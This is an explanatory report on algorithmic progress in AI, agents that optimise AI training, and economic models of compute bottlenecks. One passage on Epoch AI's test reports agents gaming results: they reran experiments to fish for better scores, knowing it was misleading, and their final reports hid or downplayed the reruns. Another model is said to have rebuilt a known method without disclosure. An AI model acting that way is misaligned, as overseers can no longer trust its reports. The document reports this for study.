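### An extrapolation from very small models

The weak point of the MIT reconstruction is that its experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Ho points out that the training runs used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and under 10<sup>17</sup> for the LSTMs, so the main result extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. A slope measured at small scale may not hold over that range.

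Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the slopes would matter. When they made the difference between the two values of α 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain across that range. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain.

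A fairer test of the LSTM might also narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings can remove most of an apparent advantage. Researchers long thought the older optimiser in these tests was inherently worse for Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. Earlier studies also disagree about whether a model's design affects how fast it improves with scale. Several found that it hardly does, but one on speech found, as the MIT group did for text, that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

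Somewhat larger experiments by a University of Chicago team support the general pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at every scale together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold, compared with 10-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale. The team took the Transformer figure from the literature and did not run its own tests at several scales, so its work only partly confirms the pattern.

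### The case that most progress is better data

The MIT experiments could not measure the benefit of better data, because they compared models by their loss on one collection of text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, despite an almost identical design and training setup. Millidge credits Qwen3's larger dataset, which was aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

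Millidge compared the newer models to a child drilled for an exam since birth. That child will outscore an untaught child of equal aptitude, but the advantage may not extend to skills outside the exam. He also pointed to spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. He admitted that he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence. To test his argument, he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

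Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), reports an experiment of this kind. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the whole period. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44-fold.

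Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, so their comparison leaves out both of the large scale-dependent changes. The 3.7-fold gain from the remaining changes is consistent with the small gains in the MIT ablations.

It is less clear whether data matters as much at the frontier. Patel and Han think careful selection helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste. A large model can absorb lower-quality text, and a developer that filters too strictly has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. The MIT group cites another study, which used runs of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations and found that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by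 no more than 3-fold. The experiment may also understate the contribution of work on models, much of which keeps very large runs stable and within memory limits. This makes more compute usable but doesn't save any at small scale.

Ho considers both explanations important and doubts that either fully accounts for the measured rate. He thinks data better explains progress in the year before his February 2026 review, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

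If data is the main source of progress, AI might take over much of the work. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many data improvements simply by training on different text and comparing the results. *AutoData* (2026) illustrates the possible gains on a small public benchmark for training language models. Switching to a different collection of text cut the time needed to reach the target score by about 27%, and the project has AI agents search for better selections within the new collection.

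Data selection has limits, however, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are subsets of the same web archive. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to give a one-time boost. They think that post-training data could keep growing and that AI systems could help produce it, for instance by designing simulated tasks for models to practise on. Millidge is more pessimistic about post-training data. He argues that if developers must pay experts to cover every skill, progress will be slow and expensive and is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

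### What better methods can do with fixed compute

In the usual model of AI progress, capability rises in step with effective compute: C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which better algorithms need more compute to be of any use:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally while A is below T, but add nothing once A reaches T.

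| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Usual model: A × T | Extreme model: min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

With T fixed at 10, capability cannot rise above 10<sup>2</sup> = 100, however good the algorithms become. Automating research would therefore bring a one-off gain if compute stayed fixed. AI researchers could double capability, from the first row to the second, but could not raise it further without more chips.

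Cunningham and colleagues consider the usual model conclusively refuted by the MIT results, which is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments with such small models. Their alternative also goes well beyond what those experiments found. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but it is already large at today's scale. On the MIT figures, a developer still using LSTMs with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations could have gained 352-fold in efficiency by switching, with no extra compute. If compute were fixed, old improvements would stop gaining value, but a new one could still provide its full benefit at the existing scale. How far AI could get would then depend on how many such improvements remain to be found.

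There are few past cases to judge by. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter concluded that software improvements alone would produce an "intelligence damp squib". Another replied that if two changes brought most of the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Forethought also sees arguments both ways. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, so future progress may be too. But each level of compute may make different improvements possible, so a company that stopped adding chips at a much higher level of compute might have many untried methods available.

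All of this concerns pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce its successes, works badly when the model is too weak to succeed even occasionally. Forethought takes this as a sign that the benefits of reinforcement learning also depend on scale, but knows of no experiment that measures how they do.

Scale may also affect which improvements researchers notice, since a method that helps a very large model can look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI researchers in any case, but if some improvements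 show up only at large scale, it would also make it harder to find the ones that have mattered most.

Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers looked for methods that would work well in larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, or for methods that needed too much compute to test. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives shape what inventors work on. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might turn to methods suited to smaller runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

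DeepSeek is a partial test, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scarcity seems to have pushed DeepSeek's researchers to save compute. But the methods that helped them most work best at large scale, so this is not evidence that equally good methods exist for small runs. The MIT ablations don't settle whether such methods exist either, because they covered methods that developers had widely adopted while compute was growing. A search aimed at fixed compute might have found different ones.

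## What AI systems achieve when they optimise AI training

AI agents can now run such a search themselves. An agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs, and it can work on one problem for days. A researcher gives it working training code, a score to improve, and a budget of time or computing power. The agent changes the code, runs a short training experiment and checks the score. If the score improves, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

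Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a simple example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project of March 2026, in which an AI agent trained a small language model in runs of about five minutes on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code by hand. Most were small adjustments, such as different constants in the optimiser. The agent even changed the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and a gain from that is closer to luck than to a better method. If the whole gain carried over to large models, it would equal about five weeks of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year.

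Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a pool of candidate programs and an automatic test to decide which versions to keep. Cunningham and Shetty report that it sped up an important kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chips, by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. The faster kernel cut the training time of Google's models by only about 1%. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of a routine's running time, so this kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it equals only about three days of normal progress in efficiency.

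### Agents against people on NanoGPT

These examples don't show how much a person could have achieved with the same budget. The NanoGPT speedrun allows a rough comparison. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and every record is public.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and concluded that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

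METR then started agents from the contest's 78th record, a run of about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5%, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would have achieved a speedup of about 4%.

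The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target loss, worked only because the agent had fitted them to that exact target. He did like GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the chips. The agent found this redesign by studying how long each training step took.

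The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking of the models. If a 1% speedup costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR may have underestimated the cost of human work. It left out about 500 hours that one contestant had spent thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The starting code also contained a few improvements that earlier agents had found, which left less for new agents to find.

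A larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, shows how quickly models have improved. The company made 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the contest, which counts training steps (updates to the model's parameters) instead of minutes. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better recipe existed but had no internet access, so they could not look up the human record of 2,600 steps.

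| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The runs differed in length because Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued the best one if it looked promising. Fable 5 also led when the company compared models after equal time, equally many experiments or equal amounts of text produced. Training in fewer steps does not always take less computing, since a more elaborate optimiser can make each step slower.

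No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but they differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result or after a bug they had introduced themselves. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed earlier changes that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the training recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that helped when combined, even though each did harm alone.

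AI companies run smaller tests of this kind before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards, documents on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has its models optimise the training of a model on a machine without graphics chips, according to Prime Intellect. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol work on the timed NanoGPT task for less than a day with one H100. System cards often compare models with people by setting a threshold, such as the score an expert would take eight or forty hours to reach. A model that passes has matched what an expert achieves in that time, but it could still fall behind if both worked for a month.

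A speedup in such a test can also be large because the original program was slow. Cunningham and Shetty mention a benchmark in which an agent made a program 142 times faster, mostly by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematical library. An AI company's training code is unlikely to contain such an easy improvement.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot is fast and cheap but can only reach the lower branches. It may find apples that people have missed, but it will run out of apples within reach while people can still pick the higher ones. The share of possible improvements that remains is:

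λe<sup>−(r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub>)</sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find. Spending on people is x<sub>H</sub> and spending on agents is x<sub>A</sub>, and r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so it doesn't help find the remaining share, 1 − λ.

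Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (λ = 0.4, r<sub>A</sub> = 1, r<sub>H</sub> = 0.1).

| Units of money spent | Improvements found by agents alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

In this example, people overtake the agents at a little over 5 units of spending, which is the expenditure horizon. By then, running the agents again adds almost nothing, because they have already found what they can. A company should switch from agents to people well before that, once another dollar spent on people brings as much as another dollar spent on agents. Here that happens after about 1.8 units, when the agents have found a third of all the improvements. People would have needed about 4 units to get that far, so the agents have saved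 the company a little over 2 units.

After the switch, people make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents have produced a one-off gain. A better AI model can reach a higher level, which brings another one-off gain before progress slows again. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to be smoother than this, partly because companies release models often and each human discovery can create new work for agents. This model of progress also leaves out the help AI gives people with their own research.

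The usual economic models predict a lasting rise in the pace of progress because they treat AI as a multiplier on researchers' work or as extra researchers. They also describe the state of knowledge with one number. The apple-picking model uses two, because two equally efficient versions of a program can leave very different amounts of improvement for an agent to find.

Its first prediction, that agents gain less from code that others have already optimised, is consistent with the experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026) describes a search that started from a basic NanoGPT recipe and cut its training time by 45%, from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Starting from Prime Intellect's tuned recipe, Opus 4.8 cut the number of training steps by 8%. When METR started it from a contest record, it cut training time by only 1.5%. The comparison is rough because these tests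 measure different things, and ordinary diminishing returns would also produce this pattern.

A more distinctive prediction is that agents stall where people do not. METR found that people's cost per 1% speedup stayed about the same as they cut the NanoGPT record from three minutes to one and a half. The agents got a smaller speedup from each extra dollar. In the January experiments, too, the models' ideas tended to stop improving early. When *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* used test results to train the model that proposed ideas, the model's average idea got better but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple ones.

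The evidence for a fixed ceiling is weaker. METR's newer agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars, so their progress slowed steeply but had not stopped. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record in its first day and another 41% over the next week. It did this partly by combining changes, whereas the apple-picking model assumes that finding one improvement doesn't affect the others.

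The limit on what AI systems can achieve also rises with each new model. In mid-2025, leading models struggled to reproduce known NanoGPT improvements even with detailed hints. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that by March 2026 agents could advance a well-optimised problem about as much as a professional could in a week, though in another passage they put it at a month. They based both figures on a loose reading of the evidence.

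Agents also differ in how deeply they change the training process. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) sorted 263 agent submissions by the part of the training code they altered. Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example through its loss function or choice of data, improved on the baseline by an average of 0.226 points, compared with 0.126 for those that only changed how the run was set up. Better agents may attempt deeper changes more often, so the deeper changes may not have caused the larger gains.

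### Can agents invent a method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a new training method, rather than tune an existing recipe. Epoch AI chose a recent human method that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then gave each model a strong existing baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, blocked internet access, and asked it to develop a new method that would beat the baseline.

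On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their working notes show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

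Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models had trouble making the idea work even when they had access to it.

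Epoch AI compared the agents with a single method that had already succeeded. Most human research projects don't produce anything as good, so a researcher with the same budget might also have failed. The test shows that the agents could not reliably match a good published result, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to optimise. These were the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original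 papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU setups. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

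The agents failed at deciding what to do with their results. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other used small tests to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents their drafts were too weak. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, they did not inflate their results.

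Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and already had their own answers in mind. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them. But the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test, although it still led Prime Intellect's.

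Results from November 2026 show the same weakness. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. The models had 12 hours and access to H100s and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to the organisation's tests. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

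### If only narrow ability improves

Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as coding and mathematics. Choosing a research question is harder to train this way, because success may take months to show and experts may disagree about it. Models could therefore become much better at optimising a given score without becoming equally good at research as a whole.

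Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a "narrow" capability for finding better algorithms from a "broad" one that is useful in the wider economy. In their model, only the narrow capability feeds back into AI research. If it were strong enough, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved slowly. Such a system might be extremely good at training models to do well on tests but poor at work that lacks clear measures of success. Cunningham and colleagues think gains would probably spread to other tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually reach harder ones.

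AI with narrow abilities may not be able to do all of AI research either. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times as efficient reduces total compute to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the gain only to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement can take it above 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for this pattern, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI cannot improve the other process. The spurt ends sooner if the process that AI improves is already close to its own limit.

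They expect AI to help most where tests are cheap, such as in making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs. Cunningham and Shetty similarly think pre-training is hard for agents because finding out whether a change works at scale can take a long, expensive run.

People can apply AI systems' narrow abilities to more problems by turning open questions into tasks with a score. Anthropic did this for the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. It ran nine agents in parallel, each starting from a different research direction, and scored their methods by how well the strong model performed. Kirgis and colleagues list the project among those in which agents beat a human baseline, though a limited one. People still had to choose the problem, the measure and the starting directions.

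Companies may also need less invention than the academic tests require. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, and estimated that this saved several weeks of researchers' time. The Decoder reports that Sol's instructions were fairly vague (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). Post-training a small model mostly means applying known methods well, which is what agents do best. Broader research work is harder for them, but they can do some of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which included planning research projects.

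Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from work with a clear score. Data selection has one, but short scored tests would have missed much of the benefit of the largest past improvements in model training. A five-minute test would have shown some of the Transformer's advantage over older networks, but almost none of the benefit of the Chinchilla correction, which became large only in training runs far too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

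## Why faster research work speeds up progress by less

An agent that writes code in minutes still has to wait for the code to run. Suppose a research project takes ten days, six for coding and analysis and four for running experiments. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 days, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the experiments would take four days, so the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

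### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work goes S times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/S)

As S grows without limit, s/S falls to zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − s). Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to scientific research in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. In one example, doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole about 1.65 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67.

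The ceiling on the overall speedup depends heavily on the share of work that AI cannot speed up. The ceiling is 10x if AI can speed up 90% of the work and 100x if AI can speed up 99%. The last steps towards full automation can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. More capable AI could take over choosing research questions, which agents still do badly, but the experiments would still need chips.

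Amdahl's law fits a single project in which each step must finish before the next can start. A researcher with several projects can write code for one while an experiment for another runs, so waiting matters less. The number of experiments the company's chips can run then becomes the limit, and economists have other formulas for modeling it.

### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the research work a person gets done in a given time. Experiment compute is the computing power a company spends on testing ideas, as opposed to the final training run. The simplest way to combine the two is a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a fixed exponent. If research labour L and experiment compute K count equally, then:

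pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L<sup>0.5</sup> × K<sup>0.5</sup>

With K unchanged, a tenfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress by 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2-fold.

Overall progress speeds up by less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. With algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast, efficiency grows 3<sup>3.2</sup>-fold, or about 32-fold, in a year. Training compute still grows 4.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 145-fold. The pace multiplier is the ratio of the logarithms:

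ln 145 / ln 13.5 ≈ 1.9

Under these assumptions, a tenfold uplift produces a pace multiplier of 1.9, and a pace multiplier of 10 would require about a 500-fold uplift.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If efficiency normally grows 10-fold a year, which was Ho's guess for all of training, the same tenfold uplift raises the pace multiplier to 2.3. Giving labour less weight lowers it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate the weights from spending, since a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. They guess that between 59% and 75% of research money goes to compute rather than researchers, and settle on two-thirds. That leaves labour an exponent of one-third, so a tenfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress 2.2-fold and overall progress only 1.5-fold.

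Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 10%, or about $500 million, went to final training runs. It based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of the training cost of each released model. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* noted the same pattern at other AI companies.

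### When labour cannot replace computing power

A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. With equal weights, a millionfold increase in labour would make algorithmic progress a thousand times as fast with no extra chips. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for a harder limit:

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so each is of little use without the other.

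With today's K, L and Y set to 1 and K held fixed, the ceiling is the value Y approaches as L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, the labour term disappears, and Y approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, that is 0.5<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. Unlimited labour would make algorithmic progress about 5.7 times as fast as today, but overall progress only about three times as fast if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year.

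| Increase in research labour | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The last column is Amdahl's law with s = 0.5, a special case of the CES function. Changing ρ from 0 to −0.4 makes only a modest difference to the result for a tenfold uplift, but changes it more than sixfold for a thousandfold uplift.

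### A number from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that compute would stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Nobody had measured ρ for AI research at the time, so Epoch AI borrowed an estimate from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) found that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. At that elasticity, if wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machinery, manufacturers use 0.7% more machinery per worker. Epoch AI thought an elasticity that low would end the acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

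The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.43. Using this value instead of the rounded −0.4 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 5. Epoch AI did not explain how it derived its claim about a tenfold improvement from the 0.7 figure. The CES function limits the rate at which efficiency can improve but not the total improvement, so the claim also requires an assumption about ideas becoming harder to find.

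Epoch AI also found that, among the kinds of software it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in efficiency, each around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether labour could replace them. Programming tools have automated much of the coding in research without any dramatic acceleration in science. Epoch AI called all this evidence low-quality and did not rule out that AI research is an exception.

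In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2-fold and 100-fold. Most of these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the benefit of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

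Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. One explanation is that a factory with too many workers for its machines eventually reorganises production. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is plausible for writing and reviewing code, but a reorganisation that depended on new experiments would be limited by the same shortage of compute.

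Davidson relies more on the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by less than 10-fold, and doubts any ceiling below 30-fold. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a situation nobody has observed. A sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and Davidson says that position deserves more work. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

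### What the past decade implies

The CES function is also hard to reconcile with AI's own history. In the 13 years after AlexNet (2012), the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four. Compute per researcher therefore rose at least 10,000-fold.

With ρ = −0.4, such a change would have made one input almost worthless. If labour and compute count equally now, then in 2012 a 1% increase in researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.02%. If they counted equally in 2012, extra compute would be almost useless today. Neither seems right, since AI companies have kept paying heavily for both. When two inputs are complements, companies should also spend a smaller share of their budgets on the one that gets cheaper. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, yet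 AI companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it.

This objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute in general. These are experiments close enough in size to the largest training runs to show what works at that scale. The largest runs have grown along with companies' stocks of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks that the number worldwide has even fallen over the past ten years, and that progress has not slowed as it would have if these experiments were a serious bottleneck.

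However, the worldwide number may not be the relevant one. A company that spends more on each final run can also spend more on experiments. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on other research compute in 2024, which could have paid for up to 900 runs that each cost 1% as much as all its final runs together.

### Four companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the amount of research it wanted. The CES function then implies:

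ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage, c is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra labour can keep speeding up progress. When σ is below 1, extra labour can speed up progress only to a limit.

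The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour seemed to be a good substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training, and the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

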